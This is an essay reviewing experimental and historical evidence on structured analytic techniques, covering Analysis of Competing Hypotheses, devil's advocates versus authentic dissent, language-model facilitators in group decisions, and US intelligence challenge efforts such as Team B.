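Karvetski and Mandel designed their experiment to answer the complaint that earlier tests had used unrealistically precise evidence. They recruited 227 Canadians with university degrees through an online panel and asked them to classify the suspects in six graffiti cases as gang members or street artists. Each case included statements by two informants and a background check that rated one of the two classifications "likely" or "highly likely". Each informant had a letter-and-number grade of the kind NATO countries use, ranging from A1 (a completely reliable source with completely credible information) to F3 (a source of unknown reliability whose information is possibly true).

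Before seeing any case, the participants stated what probability each of these labels meant to them. The researchers could then calculate what each person ought to conclude from his or her own figures. Suppose someone takes "likely" to mean 0.75 and expects an F3 informant to be right with probability 0.55 and an A1 informant with probability 0.95. The background check says that the suspect is likely to be a street artist, the F3 informant agrees, and the A1 informant says gang member. The odds that the suspect is a gang member are then

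(0.25 / 0.75) × (0.45 / 0.55) × (0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 5.2,

or a probability of about 0.84. The one excellent informant outweighs everything else. Since the answer depends on personal estimates, the experiment measured coherence and could not measure accuracy.

ACH improved none of the measures. In both groups, the probabilities for gang member and street artist added up to more than 100 per cent, by 13 to 21 points depending on the strength of the evidence. People named the suspect type they had just rated more probable only 74 per cent of the time, again with no significant difference between the groups. Both groups were also far too cautious. Rescaled to sum to 100 per cent, their answers were on average 13 points from an even split, while their own estimates implied 33.

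The six cases formed three mirror-image pairs, so someone who reasons consistently should give "gang member" in one case the same probability as "street artist" in the other. ACH users' answers differed by 22 points on average, and the control group's by 18 (p = .051). The difference is small, but it goes against the claim that a fixed procedure at least makes analysts more consistent.

Part of the trouble may lie in how participants rated unreliable informants in the matrix. A participant who thinks an informant is no better than a coin toss should give the informant's statement the same rating under both hypotheses. In practice, the ratings favoured whatever the informant had asserted, about 32 per cent as strongly as they would for perfectly reliable evidence. Karvetski and Mandel warn that three worthless informants might therefore cancel out one excellent one. The control group may have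 made the same mistake, but its members did not fill in a matrix that could reveal it.

An experiment with 227 people in two equal groups has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.37 of a standard deviation. The trial with 50 analysts needed a difference more than twice as large for the same chance of detection. The web page also led ACH users through every step, so skipped steps do not explain these results, though they may explain some of the British ones. But the participants were not analysts, and their introduction to ACH was a single slide, with further instructions along the way.

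### Counting the same evidence twice

Karvetski and Mandel told their participants to assume that the items of evidence were independent. Real reports often are not. Suppose that a defector tells the same story to two allied services and each files a report. The story is twice as likely if a factory makes nerve gas as if it makes fertiliser. If the two possibilities were equally probable at first, the first report raises the probability of nerve gas to two-thirds. The second report should leave it there, because once the first has arrived a copy of it was certain to follow under either hypothesis. In symbols,

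P(E1, E2 | H) = P(E1 | H) × P(E2 | E1, H),

and for a perfect copy the last term is 1. An analyst who takes the reports as independent doubles the odds a second time and arrives at four-fifths. In an ACH matrix, the copy gets a row of its own and counts against the fertiliser hypothesis again. ACH gives analysts no rule for such cases.

Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, included this trap in a problem with three hypotheses. ACH users tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent. The tendency grew stronger when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. Karvetski and Mandel suggest that people who notice that two rows look alike copy the ratings from one to the other. This copying is a problem because ACH adds up the rows without adjusting for the overlap.

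In the same experiment, people's probabilities were less coherent after they used ACH than before. Their accuracy after ACH did not differ significantly from a control group's, but averages of several people's answers were more accurate before ACH than after it. Karvetski and colleagues also tried a procedure that breaks Bayes' theorem into its parts. It did not improve accuracy either, and it did not solve the problem of correlated clues, which people can still count twice when they supply the formula's inputs.

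Some training in probability seems to help. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, gave 43 analysts a set of probability problems, briefly taught them to lay out the information as a branching tree, then gave them a comparable set. Their probabilities became more coherent, and the share who chose the option they had rated more probable in all eight problems rose from 53 to 83 per cent. The same people answered both sets, so practice may account for part of the gain, and they answered the second set immediately after the lesson. Still, the study shows that analysts' coherence can improve quickly, which makes it harder to blame the analysts for the lack of improvement under ACH.

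### The layout of the matrix and the habits of analysts

Researchers tested Heuer's layout, which puts the hypotheses across the top of the matrix, on 161 staff and students at a British university. Participants saw the same evidence either in Heuer's layout, in a matrix with the hypotheses in rows, or as a paragraph on each hypothesis. The researchers designed one problem so that people who counted only supporting evidence would choose hypothesis A and people who took account of contrary evidence would choose B. Overall, 56.5 per cent chose A. Most people chose B only in the group that saw the hypotheses in rows, and the choice differed significantly with the layout (p = .009). This may be because people reading along a row can finish one hypothesis before starting the next, whereas in Heuer's layout they have to keep all of them in mind.

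In a second experiment, the researchers gave problems of the same kind, all in Heuer's layout, to 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets. About 66 per cent balanced evidence for and against the hypotheses, 19 per cent relied on supporting evidence alone, and 15 per cent relied on contrary evidence alone, as ACH prescribes. Two further problems differed in how credible the items were, so that a careful reader would choose A in one and B in the other. Of those who balanced the evidence, 98 per cent did so, compared with only a third of those who relied on contrary evidence, a group of just nine people. Most of the Dutch participants evidently did not share the students' trouble with Heuer's layout, since they used both kinds of evidence.

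The researchers took this as a sign that analysts are less biased than the case for ACH assumes. The results support only part of that conclusion, because the problems came with the consistency ratings already filled in and concerned hypotheses in which nobody had a stake. They tested how analysts add up evidence, not how they interpret it when they favour one hypothesis. An older experiment, which Cheikes and colleagues set out to replicate, did test that. Pairs of US Army intelligence analysts chose the enemy's most likely line of attack and then received 45 reports, with equal numbers supporting the two leading candidates. The analysts usually recognised contrary reports as contrary but gave them less weight, and their confidence tended to rise. The bias that Heuer wanted to correct is therefore probably real, although his method has not worked in these tests.

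### What defenders can still say for ACH

Defenders of ACH can point out that no experiment has tested it under the conditions for which Heuer recommended it. His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* presents the method as especially suitable for controversial issues. On such an issue, an analyst may work for weeks with hundreds of reports, forget some of them, hear from colleagues who disagree, and have to justify the result to superiors. In laboratory experiments, the list of evidence is usually short and the session ends within a couple of hours, so participants have little to keep track of.

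Later experiments have weakened this objection but not removed it. The *Iowa* evidence was long, technical and contradictory, the graffiti cases had uncertain sources, and the German participants assessed a realistic case file. None of these changes produced a clear benefit. Whitesmith's chapter *Predicting Serial Position Effects* pools earlier experiments and finds no compelling evidence that confirmation bias or order effects work differently in intelligence problems than in others. But it also suggests that order effects depend on how much information people receive, whether they rely on memory, and whether they must answer for their judgement. A working analyst's situation differs from an experiment in all three respects, so a fair test would need to last longer and include more material.

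In another defence of ACH, a lecture to the US National Academies in December 2009, Heuer argued that accuracy was a poor test of the method, because a sound probability judgement may still be followed by the less likely outcome. He proposed judging the quality of the analysis instead. His objection holds for a single forecast about a single country, but not for experiments that compare many people's answers with a calculated probability, as the trial with 50 analysts did. His chapter also recommends ACH to analysts who want to leave an audit trail, a record of what they considered and how they reached their judgement. A reader can dispute one cell of a matrix more easily than a general impression, but the record is useful only if the conclusion came from it, and in the British trial it often did not.

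Heuer also saw ACH as a tool for teams. Specialists can each fill in the rows they understand, and where analysts disagree, the matrix can show exactly which item divides them. Some practitioners value structured techniques more for giving them a new way of seeing a problem than for calculating an answer. These claims are plausible, but neither has much evidence behind it. Most of the experiments described here do not test them, since the participants worked alone and had to choose among given answers. Researchers could test the claim about teams by comparing teams that share a matrix with teams that share only their notes, and counting how often each finds the source of a disagreement.

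If the benefit comes from prompting thought, a strict sequence of steps may not be the best way to achieve it. A team funded by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, compared unaided reasoning, a conventional step-by-step technique and TRACE, a web application that supports reasoning without imposing an order. American college graduates recruited online produced better reasoning with TRACE than in either other condition. The result favours some structure over none, but it is only indirect evidence on ACH because the step-by-step technique had no matrix and let supporting evidence count in the ranking. The team was also testing its own product. It measured the quality of the written reasoning, so the experiment does not show whether TRACE users were also right more often.

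A final possible explanation for ACH's poor results is that people in the control groups already knew its main idea, so training added little. Heuer's book has been in circulation since 1999, and more than half of the untrained British analysts drew a matrix without being asked. This may partly explain the results for analysts, but it is a poor explanation for why the Canadian graduates in the graffiti experiment did no better with ACH than without it, since few of them can have studied CIA methods.

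### Opposite verdicts on much the same evidence

Reviewers have disagreed about ACH since its first test, an experiment published in 2000 by Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant. Intelligence analysts solved two problems with or without the technique. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) reported that Folker had found significant advantages for ACH. Cheikes and colleagues called the same results mixed, because the technique had helped analysts find the right answer to only one of the problems. Their description is more exact, and an agency needs the results for both problems to judge whether ACH works in general.

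The larger disagreement is between reviews of the whole field. Coulthart's 2017 review article, based on his dissertation, rated the evidence for ACH as credible. A German psychologist later reviewed three techniques that Coulthart had rated well, and agreed with him about devil's advocacy and brainstorming but found no empirical support for ACH. A further review of seven articles on six experiments concluded that ACH as a whole does little or nothing to improve judgement and may harm it, though some of its parts might be useful. The review advised agencies not to make the technique compulsory.

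Timing explains much of this, because most of the controlled tests appeared after Coulthart had finished his review, and almost all of them went against ACH. The reviewers also used different kinds of evidence. Coulthart evaluated 12 techniques and sampled a very large literature, little of which can have tested ACH itself. A review that broad has to rely on research into the parts of a technique, such as weighing evidence or looking for contrary facts. The later critics counted only experiments in which some people used ACH and others did not. A technique can do well in the first kind of research and badly in the second if its parts are sensible but do not work together.

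Even the favourable review gives limited support to ACH as Heuer described it, which differs from an ordinary table of pros and cons by ranking hypotheses on the evidence against them. One of the main findings of *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs* was that weighing the evidence seems to matter more than looking for disconfirming evidence, and Coulthart's own experiment with 21 graduate students gave a similar result. Not all the critics were disinterested, since one of the two people who wrote the most negative review had also helped to run three of the six experiments. The other three experiments and the German test of 2026 came from separate teams, so the absence of a clear benefit does not depend on one laboratory, though the evidence that ACH does harm depends on that laboratory much more.

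The reviewers also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Someone who believes that analysts without a technique fall back on flawed intuition needs only weak evidence to justify ACH. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, consider it certainly wrong that unaided judgement must be intuitive and flawed, and probably wrong that an imperfect technique is better than nothing. They want agencies to test promising methods in rigorous experiments and then in the workplace, since a method that succeeds in one may fail in the other. ACH has so far gone through these stages in reverse order, and Heuer called it "proven" in his 1999 chapter, before Folker had published the first experiment.

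## Laboratory experiments on devil's advocates and real dissenters

Coulthart and the German reviewer disagreed about ACH, but both found support for devil's advocacy. An advocate might succeed where an ACH matrix fails because the objections come from someone else, while analysts who fill in a matrix alone write both the argument and the objections.

A devil's advocate is assigned to object, and the rest of the group usually knows it. Psychologists have asked whether this works as well as authentic dissent, in which someone really holds the opposing view. The answer matters to agencies because a manager can easily appoint an advocate but cannot order anyone to disagree sincerely.

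### Original thought and the defence of first views

In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues published two studies comparing authentic dissent with devil's advocacy. In the first, authentic dissent led people to think in more original ways, while a devil's advocate mostly led them to think of more reasons for the view they already held, which the researchers called "cognitive bolstering". If that is typical, an advocate can leave a group more attached to its first answer and also convinced that it has heard the other side.

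In that study, nobody knew what the advocate believed, so people may have assumed that the arguments were insincere. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested this by comparing an authentic dissenter with three kinds of advocate. People knew that the first agreed with the position being argued and that the second disagreed with it, but they did not know the third's opinion. This time the researchers measured the quantity and quality of the solutions people came up with, and the authentic dissenter did better than all three advocates.

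The comparison with the sincere advocate is the most informative. Group members knew that this advocate believed in the position, yet the advocate had less effect than someone who disagreed without being assigned to. Insincerity therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Perhaps the assignment itself gives listeners an excuse to discount the objection, since an advocate would have objected whatever the evidence was. A person who objects unprompted risks annoying the group and presumably has a reason for taking that risk.

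In a later review, *Better Than Individuals?*, O'Connor and Nemeth (2019) argue that authentic dissent improves thinking even when it comes from someone who is wrong and whom the others do not value. On this account, dissent helps by making the others think again, so a group does not need a dissenter who is right. In a Behavioral Scientist interview, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests a substitute for groups that have no dissenter, which is to spend several days writing out why one's decision is wrong and then answer questions about it. Nemeth thinks this is about as close to authentic dissent as an exercise can come. The idea is consistent with the two experiments, but neither tested it.

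### One-sided information search and losing investments

Nemeth's studies measured what people thought of, whereas Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, looked at what people asked to read. They put 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organisations into groups of three. In some groups all three members had favoured the same option beforehand, while in others two had favoured one option and the third another. Some groups of each type also used a devil's advocate.

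The researchers then looked at whether each group sought more information for its preferred option than against it. Mixed opinions within a group did more to prevent this one-sided search than a devil's advocate did. Confidence was important in explaining how disagreement affected the search. People who learn that a colleague reached a different answer to the same problem have reason to feel less sure, and so to look for contrary information. They have less reason to doubt themselves if the colleague is only playing devil's advocate.

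The 201 participants worked in threes, which made 67 groups, or about 17 for each of the four combinations. If the groups were divided evenly, the advocate's effect had to be at least about 0.7 of a standard deviation for the experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The result is therefore good evidence that mixed opinions worked better, but much weaker evidence that an advocate has little effect. Managers can apply the result by asking people for their opinions privately before a meeting and then choosing a team whose members disagree.

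That option is not available when everyone in the office already agrees, which is when a devil's advocate would be most useful. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) reports a discouraging result for this case. Escalation of commitment is the tendency to persist with a losing course of action, or even put more into it. Participants first stated individually how they would divide money between two alternatives, and the researchers used the answers to form like-minded and mixed groups of three. In some groups, one member had to play devil's advocate. Over a series of decisions, escalation fell in the mixed groups that used an advocate.

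The procedure seems to have supplemented real disagreement rather than replaced it, possibly because a formal role for criticism makes it easier for a real dissenter to keep disagreeing after the first decision. But less escalation is not always better, since a project that has lost money may still be the best use of new funds. Greitemeyer and colleagues discuss whether the groups' behaviour was rational. Researchers need a task with a correct answer to find out whether disagreement leads to better decisions.

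### Correct decisions when each member knows something different

Many experiments use a task called a hidden profile, in which the group as a whole has enough information to find the best option but no member can find it alone. Suppose a committee of three has to choose between candidate A, who has six strengths, and candidate B, who has four. All three members know B's four strengths, but each knows only two of A's, with no overlap. Each member therefore sees four strengths in B and two in A, and prefers B. They will discover that A is better only if they pool what they know.

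Groups are bad at finding the best option when information is scattered among their members. In the original experiment, by Garold Stasser and William Titus (1985), 83 per cent of groups chose the best option when every member had all the information, but only 18 per cent did when it was scattered. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) describes two causes. Groups tend to bargain over their members' initial preferences instead of discussing the evidence. When they do discuss it, they mostly repeat what everyone knows, because more people can mention it, and members bring up facts that support their own choices. In the committee above, all three members want B from the start, so they have little reason to discuss anything.

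Stasser and Titus found no benefit from disagreement, although it ought to help by preventing quick agreement. Their groups solved the problem 12 per cent of the time when the information was meant to divide members between two wrong options, and 24 per cent when it was meant to unite them behind one. A 2002 experiment by Brodbeck and colleagues seemed to show a large benefit. Groups in which all three members preferred different options were right in 50 per cent of cases, compared with 5 per cent of groups split two to one and none of the unanimous groups. In both experiments, however, the information the researchers handed out often failed to produce the intended preferences. Another problem with the 2002 result is that there were only three options, so a group whose three members all disagreed always included someone who favoured the right answer.

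In their 2006 experiment, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a personnel decision with four candidates. One candidate was the best and the other three were equally attractive, so all three group members could disagree with each other and still all be wrong. Groups whose members all initially favoured the same wrong candidate hardly ever chose the best one. Groups that disagreed chose the best candidate significantly more often, even when no member had initially favoured that candidate, and more often still when a member had. It made no difference whether one member dissented or all three disagreed. Disagreement helped mainly by making discussion more intensive, and to a lesser extent by making it less biased.

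This experiment is the strongest evidence that real disagreement improves decisions as well as thinking, and it supports Nemeth's claim that a mistaken dissenter can help. But it compared dissent with agreement and had no devil's advocate, so an assigned critic might have produced the same intensive discussion.

A better discussion does not guarantee a better decision either. Klocke (2007) used hidden profiles to test two kinds of group training, each aimed at one of the biases in discussion. The training increased how much information groups discussed and reduced their bias towards facts that suited their preferences, but had no effect on the quality of their decisions. Real disagreement made the exchange of information more partisan, but it reduced bias in how people evaluated that information and improved decisions in groups that had received no training. Measuring only the exchange of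 information would therefore have wrongly favoured training over real disagreement.

### What the favourable studies compared

Management researchers had meanwhile been testing devil's advocates for decades and had reached a more favourable conclusion. They often tested them alongside dialectical inquiry, in which someone builds a full counter-plan on opposite assumptions and the group debates the two plans. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that in past research both techniques improved group performance compared with unchallenged expert advice. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not.

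These findings are compatible with Nemeth's, which come from a different comparison. Suppose that groups with no challenge solve 40 problems out of 100, groups with a devil's advocate solve 50, and groups with a real dissenter solve 60. A management researcher who compares the first two groups will recommend devil's advocates, and a social psychologist who compares the last two will call them a poor imitation of real dissenters. Both are right, and the advice to an agency depends on what it can arrange. An agency that cannot find real dissenters should care about the first comparison.

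Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that the devil's advocate procedure in the management experiments also imposes a structure on the meeting, and that this structure may explain the benefit. The choice of baseline can reduce this problem. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, compared dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy with a consensus approach in groups of fast-rising middle managers working on strategic planning. A group that has to reach consensus at least discusses the problem, so it is a more demanding comparison than an expert's unchallenged report.

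The baseline also affects how to interpret the German review's conclusion about devil's advocacy and ACH. The review draws partly on the same management experiments, some of which compared the advocate with unchallenged advice, whereas the controls in the British trial of ACH were told to consider every alternative. ACH might have looked better compared with an unquestioned expert report, and devil's advocacy might have looked worse compared with people given those instructions. The review's conclusion fairly summarizes the published results, but it does not establish that an agency would gain more from one technique than from the other.

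Much of the conflict comes from the choice of baseline, and some of the rest comes from the choice of outcome. Nemeth's two studies measured thoughts and solutions, the German experiments with advocates measured information search and persistence with an investment, and Schwenk's meta-analysis concerned the quality of judgements. An advocate who fails to produce original ideas could still catch an error in a plan, because that takes only one good objection. Researchers could settle the matter by giving the same hidden profile to groups with a real dissenter, an assigned one or none, and counting how many groups choose correctly.

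### Language models as devil's advocates

A language model can play devil's advocate, which spares group members the risk of losing their colleagues' goodwill. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment on this idea with 120 small groups recruited online. Each group saw an AI system's prediction for each of eight real criminal defendants, then judged whether the defendant would reoffend within two years. The researchers had deliberately trained the system on data that left out Black defendants with few previous offences. In the cases used, its predictions were correct for 37.5 per cent of such defendants and 62.5 per cent of the others.

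The advocate was GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. In some groups it argued against the AI system's prediction, and in others against the majority's opinion. It either posted three short criticisms at the start or took part throughout. When it took part throughout, it classified each message from a participant and replied only to those that argued for the position it had to oppose, challenging their reasoning.

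Only one of the four versions, the one that took part throughout and argued against the AI system, made groups significantly more accurate than those with no advocate (p = .047). The gain was 0.135 on a standardised scale, or at most about 7 percentage points, which is one more correct prediction in every 15 cases. If the four comparisons were independent, at least one result this strong would occur by chance nearly one time in five. Arguing against the majority had no significant effect, but the difference between arguing against the majority and arguing against the AI system was not significant either (p = .064).

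The gain came mainly in cases like those in the AI system's training data. For the kinds of defendants missing from that data, where groups most needed a warning, the advocate did not reliably reduce groups' reliance on wrong predictions. Chiang and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the advocate knew nothing about the training data and so could not identify the doubtful cases. Participants' ratings may also be a poor guide to an advocate's effectiveness, since those with the most effective version talked the most but gave the lowest ratings to their own performance and their teammates' contributions.

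Chiang and colleagues used a language model as a devil's advocate, hoping it could offer genuine opposing views and so avoid the weakness of human role-players. By Nemeth's definition its dissent was still assigned, because the model opposed whatever target the researchers gave it and the groups knew it was a devil's advocate. AI debaters also argue for an assigned side that they may not hold.

A larger gain appeared in a hidden-profile experiment that used GPT-5. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three strangers to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Each candidate had ten attributes. All members saw four of them, and each member privately saw another two. In two-thirds of the groups, a model followed the chat and could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member to speak, or play devil's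 advocate when the group agreed too quickly. It sent messages either to the whole group or privately to individuals. It had no access to the candidates' ratings, so it could not give away the answer.

All three members chose the right candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without the model (32.6 per cent), and in 26 of 46 (56.5 per cent) with either form of it. This is a substantial effect, but the experiment cannot show how much of it is due to the devil's advocate, because nearly all participants received a summary, most also received a devil's advocate message, and no group had the advocate alone. The groups also had real disagreement built in, because each member's information pointed to a different candidate. With three members and three candidates, one member's information must have pointed to the right one, as in the 2002 experiment. The model may therefore have helped groups use a dissenter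 they already had, which would agree with the result on escalation.

The scoring also rewarded agreement. A group counted as wrong if two members chose correctly and the third did not, and groups with the model were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from persuading the last member, not from finding the answer. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) gives further reason for caution. It reports an earlier and larger experiment in which 281 groups with 1,475 members chose a city for a sporting event. Facilitation by GPT-4o led groups to share more information, but neither it nor a human facilitator had a significant effect on their decisions. Córdova and colleagues attribute their better result to a design that targeted three known obstacles, including early agreement. They may be right, but the two experiments also differed in model,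 task and group size.

Unlike the previous two experiments, Lee, Hwang and colleagues' (2026) *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* included a simulated hierarchy. In each of 24 Korean groups of four, three "seniors" had instructions that favoured a cautious option, and one "junior" had instructions that favoured a bold one. The seniors could recommend a bonus for the junior, so the junior had something to lose by disagreeing. Every group held one discussion without AI and one with GPT-4o. In half of the groups, the model posted its own counterarguments. In the other half, the junior could also privately send it objections, which it reworded and posted as its own.

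The researchers expected this disguise to protect the junior, but juniors who could use it felt less safe. They rated their psychological safety (how free they felt to disagree) at 3.17 on a seven-point scale, compared with an average of 4.25 for juniors in discussions without AI. Some had seen the group pass over their objections, and seniors admitted to ignoring the messages because they came from an AI. This is a weak test of authentic dissent, because there were only 12 juniors in each half and their opinions came from a role sheet. Still, it suggests that a group member's objection can lose its force when nobody openly stands behind it.

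Juniors were happier when the model only posted its own counterarguments. Their satisfaction with the outcome was more than a point higher than without AI, and they felt less marginalised. Because the tasks had no correct answer, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether any group decided better. About 80 per cent of decisions across all the discussions went the seniors' way, and the counterarguments left the decisions largely unchanged. An agency that evaluated such a system by surveying its junior analysts would have judged it a success without learning how little it affected decisions.

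## Devil's advocates, rival teams and red cells inside intelligence agencies

Devil's advocates in laboratory studies usually speak to strangers who have no past judgements to defend, whereas those inside an intelligence agency have to challenge colleagues who have years of published work. An advocate's objections inside an agency also have to reach someone who can act on them. US agencies tried devil's advocates in the 1970s and a rival team of outsiders in 1976, and the CIA has had a permanent red cell since 2001.

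### The attempt to make devil's advocacy routine after 1973

William Colby had been Director of Central Intelligence for about a month when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973. In their daily bulletin that same day, the agencies had written that a military initiative made little sense for Egypt. Colby accepted the view of Henry Kissinger, the Secretary of State, that the agencies had failed mainly at interpreting facts rather than finding them. He wrote to Kissinger, "Somehow we must build into our analytical process an automatic challenge". Colby's staff soon recommended a challenge mechanism outside the agencies, and noted that everyone wanted one but would quarrel over the details.

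General Daniel Graham, who ran that staff, began with small trials. In January 1974 one of his officers played devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts, and by November there had been three such experiments. Graham also suggested adding an "artificial" dissent, labelled as such, in an annex to estimates that passed unanimously year after year.

In November 1974 the staff finished a study of whether to make the practice permanent, based on interviews with current and former managers of analysis. Most opposed it. They said analysts should settle disagreements while drafting, many papers had deadlines too tight for a formal challenge, and an advocate drifts towards extreme positions because everyone knows it is a role. One asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a contrary view that the agencies had no reason to believe. The managers were not neutral, since the advocate would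 have been attacking their own offices' work. But psychologists who later compared assigned advocates with sincere dissenters reached a similar conclusion about role-playing.

George Carver, who headed the national intelligence officers (the officials in charge of estimates), objected in a memo titled "Devilish Advocacy" that majorities are sometimes wrong but not always. This is a serious problem because an advocate can introduce more errors than he removes. Suppose the agencies' agreed view is right in 90 papers out of 100. An advocate who persuades the drafters to correct 8 of the 10 mistaken papers, but also talks them out of 9 of the 90 correct ones, leaves them with 11 errors instead of 10. This may still be worthwhile if one of the 8 corrections warns of a war the agencies would have missed and the 9 new errors are false alarms. Carver accepted that papers needed special care when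 nearly everyone agreed on them or when an error could be disastrous.

Richard Shryock, who had led the inquiry into the 1973 failure, saw a different purpose for the challenger, which was to remind analysts of what they might have overlooked or suppressed. He did not think policymakers needed to see the result. He thought the challenger could do the job without knowing more than the analysts, provided he was free of their preconceptions, their colleagues' consensus and the large volume of daily reports.

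The study's options ranged from an occasional challenger to a new office as large as the one that produced the estimates. According to the study, managers were most willing to accept the options least likely to have any real effect. In February 1975 Graham's successor, General Samuel Wilson, sent Colby a compromise. A senior officer would act as devil's advocate only on papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial or dangerous if wrong. The officer would follow each paper through drafting and seek out real dissenters in other agencies. When a mistake could do very serious damage, the advocate and the official in charge of the paper would also report to the Director in writing. Later experimental evidence gives the plan some support. In groups whose members already disagreed, assigned advocates reduced persistence with a losing investment.

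The declassified files contain no decision by Colby, who left office within a year, and no formal system followed. The idea still came up occasionally. A 1977 study reported that a devil's advocate had been "very useful" on one estimate, and in 1982 a review panel recommended trying the technique on one or two subjects. Marchio, in *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* (2026), argues that many analytic reforms of the 1970s disappeared in this way and that the agencies had to rediscover them after the attacks of 2001 and the Iraq war. Marchio worked on the analytic standards that followed, so this is partly an insider's history.

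Israel, which had suffered far more from the surprise of 1973, did create a permanent unit, a review office within military intelligence that was meant to criticise assessments and argue the opposite case. US officials knew of it, since the CIA's journal reprinted an Israeli officer's article in 1985 on how the "devil's advocate shop" worked and what it needed to succeed. Israel still had such an office in October 2023, when its intelligence services failed to foresee the Hamas attack. That failure shows that a permanent devil's advocate does not guarantee warning, but it is little evidence of how often one helps. The office may have prevented other mistakes, and such a unit can also raise the right doubt without persuading anyone.

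### Team A and Team B

A National Intelligence Estimate is the US agencies' joint judgement on a subject, and the one on Soviet nuclear forces appeared every year. In August 1975 a board of outside advisers to President Ford, which believed these estimates understated the Soviet build-up, asked for a competing analysis. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, put the board off, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed to one in 1976.

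The board had some reason to complain. Garthoff recounts in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that the 1964 estimate forecast 400 to 700 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, when there were 1,371. But the estimators had also made the opposite mistake in December 1957, when they forecast that the Soviet Union would have up to 500 such missiles by mid-1961, when it had four.

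The regular drafters, known as Team A, continued work on the 1976 estimate while three groups of outsiders used the same intelligence to write their own reports. One group covered air defence and another covered missile accuracy. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, covered Soviet objectives and is the one people usually mean by Team B. Its members included Graham, who had retired by then.

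Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) describes the members as "deliberately selected" from analysts who took a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. They were asked to see whether they could make a good case that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the agencies' estimates indicated. They had twelve weeks, which they admitted was too short. Unlike a devil's advocate, they believed what they were arguing, so their dissent was authentic in the psychologists' sense, although the organisers had chosen them for the direction of their disagreement.

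The two sides differed more over the purpose of Soviet weapons than over their number. The official estimate for 1976 stated that the Soviet Union was striving for forces that would leave it better placed than the United States after a nuclear war. It did not say whether Soviet leaders thought this was realistic. The State Department's analysts dissented because they found the estimate too alarming, and the armed services' analysts because they found it too mild. Team B concluded that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war, were seeking superiority, and might present the greatest danger between about 1980 and 1983. It accused the estimators of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear weapons as Americans did.

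### How the claims compare with later evidence

Nobody could check most of these claims at the time. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) later compared the US estimates with the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior Soviet adviser on the defence industry. The missile and silo figures below come from Podvig, and the bomber and spending figures come from Garthoff. Accuracy is given as the radius of the circle within which half the warheads land, so a smaller figure means a more dangerous missile.

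| Subject | US estimate | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bombers built by 1984 | 500 (Team B) | 235 |
| Accuracy of the first missiles with several separately aimed warheads | 470 metres in 1974, about 400 after 1976 (official) | 650 to 700 metres |
| Accuracy of the improved versions | 220 to 280 metres (official) | 350 to 430 metres |
| Blast pressure that missile silos could withstand | 5,000 pounds per square inch or more (official) | 1,500 at most |
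| Yearly growth in military spending from 1976 | 4 to 5 per cent (official) | about 2 per cent |

In all five rows the US figure makes the Soviet Union look more formidable than it was. Podvig concludes that Soviet missiles could not destroy American missiles in their silos until 1991, and then only barely, though US intelligence had reported that ability a decade earlier. Garthoff considers virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the estimate wrong. He had opposed this school of thought since the 1970s, but the bomber count does not depend on his opinions. Team B was more accurate about the past. It pointed out that the agencies had put Soviet military spending in 1970 at about half its real level, an error the agencies had already begun to correct.

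Its treatment of submarine warfare shows how a committed team can go wrong. US intelligence had found no sign that the Soviet Union had deployed a way of detecting submarines without using sound. Because the Soviet research effort was so large, Team B found this absence hard to understand and suggested that some such system might already be in service. Suppose, for illustration, that analysts had thought a secret system 40 per cent likely, and that such a system would have had an even chance of escaping notice. Finding nothing should then have lowered their estimate to

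(0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1) = 0.25.

Heuer was right that missing evidence is not enough to reject a hypothesis when an adversary hides things well. But missing evidence cannot make the hypothesis more likely unless a hidden system would leave fewer traces than no system at all.

Soviet intentions are harder to settle. According to Podvig, the Soviet programme concentrated on missiles that could survive an attack and be used to retaliate, and dropped plans for guided warheads that would have made a first strike easier. Garthoff knows of no evidence that Soviet leaders believed they could win a nuclear war, though he concedes that the debate still cannot be fully resolved. Team B still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints parts of its report and argues that some of the faults Team B found, such as judging each weapons programme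 in isolation, persist in US assessments of other adversaries.

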